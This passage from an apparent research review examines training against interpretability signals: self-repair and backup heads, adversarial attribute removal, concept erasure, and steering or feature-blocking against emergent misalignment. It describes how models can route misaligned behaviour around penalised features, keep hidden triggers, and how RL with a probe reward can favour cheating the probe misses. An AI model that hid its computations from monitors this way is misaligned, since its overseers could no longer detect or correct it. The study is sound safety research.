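Testing how a model responds to corrected concepts would not reveal this dependence because, as Debot and Marra point out, a model can make heavy use of its concepts and still get much of its answer from the side channel. In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network without asking it to predict any concepts, but overwrote some of its neurons with the true concept values during training. The network also learned to respond to such corrections. A good response therefore shows that a model can use a concept when someone supplies it, but not that the model relies on the concept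 without that correction.

Debot and Marra tested several designs on celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "blond hair", and on pairs of handwritten digits that the model had to add. Models trained only for accuracy, with nothing to discourage them from using their side channels, depended heavily on them. They did so even in the addition task, where the concepts were sufficient and some of the models could have computed the answer from them.

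They then added a penalty on the difference between the model's predictions with and without the side channel. In the addition task, models with a flexible final step could now reach high accuracy while barely using the side channel. A model with a linear final step had relied on many unlabelled neurons to predict whether the person in a photograph was young. With the penalty, its largest weights moved to concepts such as grey hair, and its accuracy fell from 84.94% to 84.75%.

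A model may also need a side channel when no concepts are missing. For example, the correct answer might be yes only when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two can express that rule, so a model with a linear final step will fail even if it predicts both concepts perfectly. The side channel can fix this by carrying "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". In the addition task, models with a linear final step were accurate only when they relied on the side channel, so making that step easy to read had moved part of the calculation to where nobody could read it.

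The independence score covers only the declared side channel. Debot and Marra assume that developers have dealt with leakage through the concepts separately. In their written loss, the final step learns from the true concept labels, so putting extra information into the network's concept scores doesn't lower the loss. But they say that the penalty also works when both parts train together. Training can then lower the task loss by moving the information missing from the penalised side channel into the concept scores, as happened to z. The independence score would rise while the explanation became less accurate. A developer could check for this by turning off the side channel and replacing the concept scores with the true labels. If accuracy falls even though the labels are more accurate than the scores, the scores were probably carrying something besides their concepts.

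## Do networks keep backup copies of a computation?

When Golechha and colleagues switched off a cluster of neurons, the rest of the model may have made up for part of the loss. This can happen in any ablation, and the best-studied case is a group of attention heads in GPT-2 small.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences with two names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Three "name mover" heads attend to that name and copy it to the output. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's, which corresponds to about 35 times the probability.

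The team then ablated all the name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. To their surprise, the difference between the logits fell by only 5%. Other heads were now copying the right name. The team called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. In the intact model, four of them behaved much like ordinary name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mainly copied the wrong name. So at least half of the backups were not simple duplicates of the name movers.

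The full explanation was a circuit of 26 heads, including the backups. To check whether it was complete, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. The results agreed closely when they removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one type. But an automated search found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 logits apart, so the circuit missed some of the ways the model did the task.

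GPT-2's training used dropout, and Wang and colleagues suspected that this had made the model robust to losing parts of itself.

### Direct and total effects

Networks can develop backups without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For some attention layers, this caused a later attention layer to contribute more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect.

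They compared two measures of a component's importance. The *direct effect* of an ablation is how much the output changes if every other component keeps its normal output. The *total effect* is how much the output changes if later components can respond. The total effect was smaller in most layers, even though an ablation could also disrupt components that depend on the missing one. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where later components restored about 70% of the lost logit.

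Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit. The direct effect of ablating it is −1.0. But when we ablate it and let the rest of the model run, the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the difference:

self-repair = total effect − direct effect = −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7

This 0.7 could come from a backup that contributes nothing while the head is active and 0.7 when it is off. It could also come from a counterweight, a later component that normally reads the head's signal and subtracts 0.7 from the logit. Without the head, the counterweight has nothing to subtract. Ablating the later component as well tells the two apart:

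| Later component | Change in logit: ablate the head | Ablate only the later component | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Backup | −0.3 | 0 | −1.0 |

The self-repair score is 0.7 whether the head has a backup or a counterweight, but only the backup preserves the head's function. The head and its counterweight together contribute 0.3, and ablating the head removes all of that contribution.

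The final normalisation step can produce the same score even if later components don't compensate, because the residual stream usually shrinks when a head is missing and normalisation scales it back up. Suppose the right answer's logit is 15 and removing the head lowers it to 14. If normalisation then scales everything up by 5%, the logit becomes 14.7. Holding the scale fixed during the ablation would reveal the full drop of 1.0.

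McGrath and colleagues found backup attention layers that did more after an ablation. They also found that some late MLPs normally reduced the logit of the leading answer, and reduced it less when an attention layer that promoted that answer was missing. These MLPs mattered more towards the end of the network, and accounted for almost all of the response to ablating layer 23 of 32. The 70% figure therefore overstates how much of the function backups preserved.

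### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads instead of whole layers, in models from several families. They tested Pythia-1B, for example, on a million tokens from its training data. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes the model predicted the right token more strongly after losing a head that had supported that token.

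Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer of models where no attention block or MLP comes after them, so only the final normalisation could have caused the repair. The researchers roughly estimated that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Counterweights explained another part of the repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect. The neurons that respond can vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

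Attention heads can also counteract other components. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small that lowers a token's score if earlier layers predict it and it has appeared earlier in the text. This keeps the model from copying too confidently. If a researcher ablates the head doing the copying, the suppressing head has less to suppress, and this reduced suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task.

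Two recent papers estimate a smaller contribution from normalisation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of name task in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. When they ablated the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from changes in other heads and MLPs, 0.32 from weaker suppression, and 0.14 from normalisation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to normalisation. They swapped a signal for its opposite, which probably changed the size of the residual stream less than deleting it would have.

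### Were the backups already active?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that what looks like a spare part starting up is really a counterweight letting go. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers varied the strength of this signal, λ, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (its value for the opposite statement). For most of the later units they tested, the contribution to the right answer was close to a straight line:

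contribution = own + γ × λ

Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they contributed more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well. If the units had switched on only after the signal disappeared, their contributions would have stayed flat and then jumped. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

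This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but a negative slope alone doesn't distinguish a counterweight from a backup. In the invented example, as the head's signal fades from 1 to 0, the counterweight's contribution rises from −0.7 to 0 and the backup's from 0 to 0.7. If both changes are gradual, the slope γ is −0.7 for each. They differ in *own*, the contribution when the signal is neutral, which is 0 for the counterweight and 0.7 for the backup.

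By this standard, GPT-2's backup heads do preserve the function. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three name movers on a new set of prompts. The eight backups' combined direct contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, and the logit gap between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the gap by another 0.57 logits. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, as one would expect if one group could cover for the other. Most of the backups' response remained when the researchers froze normalisation.

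The response grew steadily as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, so Ahmad and colleagues may well be right that it is gradual. But a gradual response can still come from a component that keeps supporting the right answer by itself.

It is less clear how common such backups are elsewhere. Gong and colleagues look for heads whose ablation does more damage when a chosen set of heads is already missing. They tried this on eight other models, using heads that continue repeated sequences. In all eight, adding the heads they found to an incomplete circuit improved it more than adding random heads did, but it beat the simpler approach of adding the next few heads of the same kind in only five.

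Self-repair may also be weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after ablations that each removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, made up for slightly more than the entire loss. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38 logits. One reason is that the smallest model normally suppresses the right name by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest, so it can recover more by reducing that suppression. The other attention heads also compensated much less in the larger models. Models from the OPT family showed a similar trend. If the trend holds for other tasks, ablations would be less misleading in large models, but 12 billion parameters is small by current standards.

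### Why would a model that nobody ablated repair itself?

No component of a language model suddenly disappears during normal use, so spare capacity seems wasteful. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training updates might occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can work without it. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture. Dropout itself could still have contributed to GPT-2's backups, since it favours copies. None of these studies ran the cleaner test of training the same model with and without dropout.

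Counterweights are easier to explain because they are useful in the intact model. In the four smaller Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues found that the middle layers favoured the right name more strongly than the final output did. Suppression in later layers may correct this overshoot. During training, the suppression broadly rose and fell with the overshoot, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

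Layers also partly cancel each other's output on ordinary text. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured whether neighbouring layers write in similar or opposite directions, on a scale from 1 (the same) to −1 (opposite). In five of seven model families, the average was about −0.2. OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition between layers after 5% of its training, but the pattern had begun to appear by 21% and then grew stronger. When the researchers removed one layer's contribution, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the removed contribution instead of opposing it, especially early in the network. So correction learned in normal training can look like repair after an ablation.

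The two families without this pattern, GPT-2 and Phi, both use dropout, and Patrawala and colleagues think this may be why they lack it. If so, dropout would reduce one source of self-repair while increasing another, but two families are too few to tell.

Backup heads may also have other functions. Rushing and Nanda report that GPT-2's backup name movers copy names in other kinds of text. They suggest that several heads can respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the earliest one to act cancels the signal for the rest. In support of this, the backups began copying names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. The explanation can't cover every case, though. Other heads didn't seem to compensate for the loss of heads that continue repeated sequences, and some tasks may be too complicated for several heads to each perform.

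The training data may make overlapping abilities useful to learn. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, point out that text often contains several separate clues to the same hidden fact. For example, many different sentences in a medical article indicate its topic. A network that learns a separate route for each clue can lose one route and still infer the topic. The researchers trained small transformers on two kinds of artificial data with similar surface statistics, but only one kind had a hidden variable shared across the whole sequence. The Hydra effect was significantly stronger with the shared variable. In a larger experiment, it emerged in a model trained on text from an artificial grammar, but not in one trained on text where each token depended only on the few tokens before it.

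This is probably the most direct evidence for why repair develops without ablation, but it doesn't distinguish backups from counterweights, because the measure counts any increase in a later layer's support for the right token. According to the accompanying theorem, removing one of the routes doesn't lower the right token's average score at all. In Chinchilla, however, later layers restored only about 70% of the drop, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail there.

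### When training suppresses a component

Suppose a developer wants GPT-2 to stop copying names and adds a penalty on the output of its three name movers. Once that output reached zero, so would the penalty, but the model would still copy names. Going by Gong and colleagues' numbers, the backups would preserve about 89% of the gap between the names without any new learning.

The backups would probably also compensate during training, when the penalty had only weakened the name movers. Gupta and colleagues damaged ten heads in the smallest Pythia model by storing their weights with only 4 bits each. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. A developer therefore has to test the behaviour directly, and ablating the suppressed component will not reveal what else supports that behaviour.

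However, self-repair doesn't show that training creates new copies. It happens within one forward pass, while the weights stay fixed, so whatever compensates must already have been able to perform the computation. Training could also move the computation from the penalised component to others, including some that couldn't perform it before. Self-repair doesn't settle whether that happens, or whether behaviour returns after training blocks particular features.

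To test this, researchers would need to use a penalty to suppress a component during training, train a second copy of the model for equally long without the penalty, and compare the backups in the two. None of the studies of self-repair above did this. The closest is *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), which measured self-repair while training a model further on the name task. For one of GPT-2's name movers, self-repair grew roughly linearly and then changed abruptly. So more training can change how much self-repair occurs, but this training rewarded the task and didn't suppress any component. Self-repair was also measured in logits, so it can rise without any new backup. If the head's direct effect doubled from 1.0 to 2.0 and the model still made up for 70% of it, self-repair would rise from 0.7 to 1.4.

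The linear networks with two parallel paths provide better evidence. Depriving one path of input made the other learn more, so weakening a path did change the weights. But those networks were still learning the feature for the first time, whereas a finished language model may already have backups when a developer suppresses one of its components.

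## What happens when training pushes directly on a probe or a feature?

A penalty on GPT-2's name movers would target specific attention heads. A developer can also target specific content, by penalising a probe's output or a chosen feature's activation. Such a penalty is computed from the model's activations, so gradient descent can lower it by changing how the model represents the content, whether or not the model's behaviour changes.

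### The gradient through a probe

Suppose a probe multiplies a list of activations h by its own weights w and adds up the results. It then converts this score, w·h, into a probability p that the text contains, say, Arabic. If the developer adds λp to the loss, the chain rule of calculus gives the slope of the penalty for each weight θ in the model:

slope = λ × p(1 − p) × (w · ∂h/∂θ)

The last factor measures how far a small change in θ moves the activations along the direction the probe reads. The factor p(1 − p) measures how strongly the probability responds to the score. The formula has no term for what the model writes. Weights in layers after the probe cannot affect h, so the penalty doesn't act on them.

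Training therefore rewards any change that moves the activations against w. Suppose Arabic text produces the activations (1, 0) and other text produces (0, 0). The probe has learned the weights w = (0.8, 0.6), perhaps because the second activation was often high in its Arabic examples, so its score for Arabic text is 0.8. The smallest change that brings the score to zero moves the activations to (0.36, −0.48). The first activation still has 36% of its original signal, which a later layer could scale back up, and a new probe could easily distinguish (0.36, −0.48) from (0, 0).

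The penalty also has less effect on the model as the probe's output p falls, because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.01. Once the probe has stopped detecting Arabic, the penalty barely changes the model further, even if the model still writes Arabic.

A developer could keep retraining the probe so that it keeps tracking the signal. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda guesses that this would make the training more effective but also more dangerous. If the probe stays frozen, a new probe trained afterwards will probably still work. Retraining the probe regularly, for example every 100 steps, would push the model towards representations that are hard for any probe to read. He presents these as intuitions that researchers still need to test.

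### Removing demographic attributes from text

An older line of work retrains the probe continuously. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) wanted classifiers that could not take an author's race, gender or age into account. They trained some small networks to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji, and others to predict whether it had mentioned another user. In each network, an encoder turned the tweet into a list of activations, and a classifier used this list to make the prediction.

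A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the protected attribute from the same activations. The adversary learned to lower its own error, while the encoder learned to raise it:

encoder's loss = task loss − λ × adversary's loss

Elazar and Goldberg implemented this with a gradient reversal layer. The layer passes activations to the adversary unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation, so the encoder's updates hinder the adversary instead of helping it.

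The method seemed to work, since the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing when each attribute has two equally common values. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary.

| Task and attribute | Fresh probe, no adversary in training | Fresh probe, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
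|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

For gender and age, about four-fifths of the probe's advantage over guessing survived. Anyone who looked only at the adversary would have thought almost nothing was left. On tweets not used in training, a fresh probe did even better at predicting race from the sentiment encoder, with 59.7% accuracy.

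Fresh probes also recovered the attributes from the tweets the adversary was trained on, so the adversary had not simply memorised those tweets. Rare words may be part of the explanation. The tweets for which fresh probes consistently identified the author's race contained rarer words, and training may have updated the representations of those words too seldom to remove the information about race. I suspect timing matters too. The encoder changes at every step, so it only has to defeat an adversary trained on slightly older activations, whereas a fresh probe trains on activations that no longer change.

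Stronger adversaries helped somewhat. With five adversaries at once, a fresh probe's accuracy on race fell from 56.0% to 54.8% in the sentiment task, but with ten, the encoder could not learn the task. Larger adversaries and higher values of λ helped in some settings and made results worse in others.

The encoder might keep more information about race if race helped with the task. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by making one race account for 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. The fresh probe's accuracy was 73.5% without the adversary and 60.6% with it. More information remained than with the balanced data, but in both cases the adversary removed slightly more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, so the proportion left barely depended on whether race helped with the task.

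These results show that a detector's failure during training is poor evidence that the information has gone from the activations, even if the detector keeps learning throughout. They don't show whether the task classifier used an author's race. Finding out would require ablating the remaining signal.

### Erasing a concept from linear readers

*LEACE* (2023) offers a mathematical guarantee that covers every linear classifier, instead of training networks against each other. A linear classifier only multiplies activations by weights and adds up the results. The central theorem is that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at predicting a concept if and only if the average activations are the same for every value of the concept.

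The proof that equal averages are enough assumes that the loss is convex, as the usual training losses for classifiers are. Replacing every example with the average of its group then never makes a linear classifier do worse. If the averages are all equal, this replacement makes every example identical, so the classifier can do no better than always giving the same answer.

To erase a concept with two values, it is therefore enough to close the gap between two averages. The LEACE formula then amounts to

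new x = x − s(x) · d

where d is the difference between the two averages, and s(x) is a linear score whose own average differs by 1 between the groups. Many scores would close the gap, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least. Suppose two equally large groups have average activations of (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the two activations are uncorrelated. Then d is (2, 0), and s(x) is half the amount by which the first activation exceeds 2. The point (4, 0) becomes (2, 0). Every other point also gets a first activation of 2, and the second activation never changes.

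Two languages can have the same average activations and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose a single activation is always 0 for English, while for Arabic it is −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 the rest of the time. Both averages are 0, so LEACE would change nothing, but a nonlinear function such as the absolute value can identify Arabic perfectly. Two neurons would be enough to compute it, one for positive values and one for negative values.

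*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even the linear guarantee covers only average convex loss, so a linear score can still carry information in how it ranks examples. In this example, the raw activation ranks English above Arabic two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for an uninformative score. A cut-off at −0.5 would classify 83% of a balanced sample correctly, although a linear classifier trained on an ordinary loss would not find it.

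Neural networks have nonlinear steps, so a later layer can turn what LEACE leaves behind back into a signal that a linear probe can read. This is a good reason to use concept scrubbing, a procedure from *LEACE* that applies the erasure at each layer in turn. The guarantee then holds for linear readers at every layer, but a nonlinear computation can still use whatever survives between two erasures.

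LEACE edits a network that has finished training, so the network cannot adapt to the edit. If a developer kept training with the erasure in place, the task loss could push the network toward representations with equal averages but different shapes, like the one for Arabic above. LEACE's guarantee also would not have ruled out the success of Elazar and Goldberg's fresh probes, because it covers only linear probes and theirs contained a nonlinear step.

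### Fine-tuning with a concept ablated

Some methods change a model's activations during training without giving the model a score to lower. Researchers have mostly tried them on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. After this fine-tuning, about 20% of GPT-4o's answers to test questions were misaligned.

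Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Nanda and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept from the activations while the model learns. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the procedure. The developer first fine-tunes the model normally and compares its activations before and after. This yields candidate directions, either the main directions of change or features from a sparse autoencoder. A person or another model reads the text that activates each direction most and picks out those that represent the unwanted concept. The developer then starts again from the original model, and removes the chosen directions throughout fine-tuning:

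h ← h − Q Qᵀ h

The columns of Q are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If the only chosen direction is that of the first activation, the ablation changes (3, 4) to (0, 4). At deployment, the developer removes the ablation, so the model can use these directions again.

Ablation also removes the gradient along the ablated direction, because a small change along that direction before the ablation affects nothing after it. The gradient therefore creates no pressure at that point to strengthen or disguise the concept. A probe penalty, by contrast, pushes the activations to change whenever the probe's reading is above zero.

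The data can still push the model towards misalignment through other directions. But the model can also learn to write insecure code without becoming generally malicious, which is the kind of acceptable alternative that Nanda considers important. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) suggests that such methods work by removing a shortcut that would have lowered the loss.

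According to the same paper, ablation reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) objects that the result covers only two models, and that the method needs a sparse autoencoder and human interpretation for each model. An autoencoder isn't always necessary, since the tenfold reduction used the main directions of change instead, but someone or something still has to interpret those directions.

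Riché and colleagues tested the method more widely, in nine setups with models from five families. In each, the training data showed one trait the model should learn, such as answering in French, and one it should not, such as giving harmful advice. On average, other methods better balanced keeping the first trait with suppressing the second. But the uncertainty was large, and the team found the directions to ablate using a separately trained add-on to the model, which may have affected how well the ablation worked.

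### Supplying the trait during training

Preventative steering appears to do the opposite, adding the unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced it in 2025 along with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up.

To find a persona vector, a developer writes pairs of instructions, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite, and collects the model's answers. The vector v is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. During fine-tuning, the developer adds α·v to the residual stream at every token, where α sets the strength.

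As an invented example, suppose a model fits the training data best when its activation along v is 5, and the activation starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to add 5. If steering already adds 5, the gradient along v is zero, so the weights add nothing, and the activation returns to 0 when the developer removes the vector. If steering adds only 3, training changes the weights to add the other 2, and that part of the trait remains at deployment. If steering adds 7, training changes the weights to add −2, and the model ends up with less of the trait than it started with.

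Riché and colleagues provide some evidence for this explanation from a related method, inoculation adapters. They train a small set of extra weights to produce the unwanted trait, attach them during the main fine-tuning, and then discard them. In most setups, attaching these weights lowered the loss at the start of fine-tuning, as expected if they already explained part of the data. Random weights of the same size did almost nothing to suppress the trait.

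In the 2025 post *follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 6% to 93%, but also made it more likely to make things up elsewhere. Preventative steering returned this tendency to its original level while the model still learned 79% of the facts. Subtracting the vector from the finished model instead, strongly enough to reduce the tendency equally, cut accuracy on the facts to 37%.

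They also steered during training on ordinary medical data that didn't encourage bad traits. Sycophancy and fabrication fell from their usual levels to about zero, which fits the overshoot in the example. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that this test does not measure safety. They fine-tuned three models on data full of invented claims or sycophancy, with different amounts of steering, and checked how often the models complied with harmful requests. Steering against invented claims changed compliance far more than it changed how often the models invented claims. In Qwen2.5-7B, compliance with one set of harmful requests fell from 72% to 4%, while the model still invented claims 77% of the time.

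This improvement may mostly have reversed damage from the fine-tuning data. Training on invented claims had made all three models much more compliant with harmful requests than training on sycophancy had. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, some in the unsafe direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate rose from 8% to 12%, and in Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests on another test rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

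Tang and colleagues also suppressed the traits much less completely than Chen and Arditi did. One possible reason is that they steered at only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at all of them. Tang and colleagues also used different data, which they chose to teach the trait strongly.

A model could also learn to show the trait only when the intervention is present. When Riché and colleagues attached weights trained for an unrelated trait, both the unwanted trait and the wanted one still became somewhat weaker at deployment. They think both traits may have become conditional on the extra weights. Such a condition is harmless if nothing at deployment resembles it, but that is hard to guarantee.

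Dubiński and colleagues found similar conditional behaviour with other remedies for emergent misalignment. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 25% of the same questions when the prompt asked for a format resembling code. They studied changes to the data and the prompts, so their result doesn't measure how often ablation or steering leaves such triggers behind. But a low rate of misaligned answers to standard questions cannot show that either method has removed the behaviour.

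### Blocking twenty features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, also penalise a reading, but they chose the features for their effect on behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice, which made it misaligned on unrelated questions. They used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 of 32 to find the features that had changed most. They then added each promising feature to the original model to see whether it caused misalignment, and reversed it in the misaligned model to see whether that reduced misalignment. They kept the 20 features with the strongest effects among those that did both.

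They fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on these features. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty on each token is

max(0, current activation − original activation)²

If the original activation is 0.2 and fine-tuning raises it to 0.7, the penalty is 0.25. If fine-tuning lowers it to 0.1, the penalty is zero. For features that fall with misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases instead. It discourages movement in the harmful direction while leaving features free to move the other way.

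Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to the test questions were misaligned. A penalty strength of λ = 1,000 reduced this to 21%, and λ = 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, though 12% of answers were then incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad training data, such as health advice and insecure code. Across six domains, a λ of 13,000 cut misalignment by 93% on average and raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points.

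The narrow task in this experiment was giving bad advice, and the models still learned it almost as well. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose this task deliberately, because blocking general misalignment is harder when the training data is harmful. For a similar loss in performance on the narrow task, their method reduced misalignment more than preventative steering did.

The choice of features mattered. Penalising 20 random features had no effect, and penalising the 20 that had changed most helped only partly. Many features evidently change along with misalignment without causing much of it.

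### How the misalignment came back

All these results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. With λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features had not become active again, and the penalty could not be used to detect the misalignment.

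This meets the definition of obfuscation, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the model was trying to evade the penalty. Once the features were back at their original levels, the penalty and its gradient were both zero. The training data still rewarded bad advice, and the penalty didn't discourage other ways of producing it. Self-repair alone cannot explain the behavior's return, because the return took more training.

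The researchers considered three explanations:

- The autoencoder's features might have changed their meaning, so that the penalty no longer targeted the right thing.
- Layers after the penalty might have learned to produce misalignment themselves.
- Earlier layers might have started to send it through other directions at layer 20.

The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well after the extra training, which is some evidence that the features didn't change. But the dictionary as a whole could still fit the activations even if individual features had come to represent something different.

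There is stronger evidence that the later layers did not produce the misalignment on their own. Misalignment also returned when the researchers froze every layer after layer 20. They then took a model in which it had returned and, for each token it generated, replaced the activations at layer 20 with those of the original model. Misalignment fell to zero and the answers stayed coherent, although the weights of the later layers were unchanged. Those layers therefore needed a signal from layer 20 or earlier to produce misalignment.

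To look for that signal, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the same model. They found 20 features at layer 20 that could still cause or reduce misalignment, with an average effect about 60% as large as that of the original 20. When they blocked 100 features drawn from both searches, misalignment remained lower throughout the longer training but did not disappear. Part of the improvement may come simply from blocking more features, since larger sets generally reduced misalignment in their other experiments too.

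This is the most direct evidence so far that a model can move an unwanted computation out of reach of an interpretability penalty. Unlike with the SoLU models, researchers watched the behaviour return, confirmed that the penalised features' activations stayed low, and found other features that could take their place. They did not show that these features accounted for all of the returning misalignment, and some of it could have passed through directions the autoencoder doesn't represent.

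Concept ablation leaves the same kind of gap, because it removes only the directions somebody has selected. Preventative steering supplies a fixed vector, and the weights can learn any part of the trait that the vector doesn't provide. It is unknown whether misalignment would return as easily with either method. Riché and colleagues compared both after one pass through the data, when blocking also looked successful. Repeating their comparison over several passes, with a new search for features after each, would test this with fairly little compute.

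## What happens when a probe's reading is used as a reward?

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised 20 features, gradient descent could calculate which weight changes would lower the penalty. Reinforcement learning has less information to work with, because training uses only the total score for each text the model writes, even if a probe determines part of that score.

### The policy gradient

Write π(y) for the probability that the model produces the text y, and R(y) for the reward that text earns. The average reward is the sum of π(y)·R(y) over all possible texts. If the reward for each text is fixed, changing a weight θ affects the average only by changing the probabilities. Since the slope of π is π times the slope of log π, the slope of the average reward is

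slope = average of R(y) × ∂ log π(y)/∂θ

where the average runs over texts the model itself writes. This is the policy gradient. A sample of texts is enough to estimate it. For each one, the training procedure works out how to make the text more probable and multiplies that change by the reward. In practice it first subtracts a typical reward, such as the average for several answers to the same prompt, so that worse-than-usual texts become less probable.

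Now suppose the reward is a task score minus λ times a probe's reading of the model's activations. The activations depend on the weights, so the reward for a given text is no longer fixed, and the true slope has a second term:

slope = average of [R(y) × ∂ log π(y)/∂θ + ∂R(y)/∂θ]

The second term, the gradient through the probe, measures how the reward would change if the activations changed but the text stayed the same. Policy-gradient methods leave it out because they treat every reward as a plain number. According to the LessWrong essay *the most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al.) proves this for all the reinforcement learning methods now widely used on language models.

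Two models could write exactly the same texts even if the first has activations that trigger the probe and the second has rotated activations that don't. A probe in the loss pushes training from the first model towards the second, but the policy gradient doesn't, even though the second model would earn more reward.

### Any text that scores well

The reward still favours every text that earns a high reward, including texts the probe gets wrong. In the earlier invented example, the model's honest attempts earn 0.6 on average, while cheating earns 0 if the probe catches it and 1 if the probe misses it. If the model starts out honest half the time, its average reward is 0.31. For simplicity, we treat each kind of answer as a single text with its own adjustable score. The policy gradient then changes each score by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average.

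| Kind of answer | Probability | Reward | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0.6 | +0.145 |
| Cheating, caught | 0.49 | 0 | −0.152 |
| Cheating, missed | 0.01 | 1 | +0.007 |

Cheating that the probe misses gets the highest reward, but early in training, honesty is reinforced about twenty times as strongly because the model writes honest answers far more often, so honesty spreads fastest. Once nearly all answers are honest, the average reward is about 0.6, and missed cheating still gets 0.4 more than that. With enough training, missed cheating will take over unless it has become so rare that the model never produces it. A short training run can therefore look safer than a long one.

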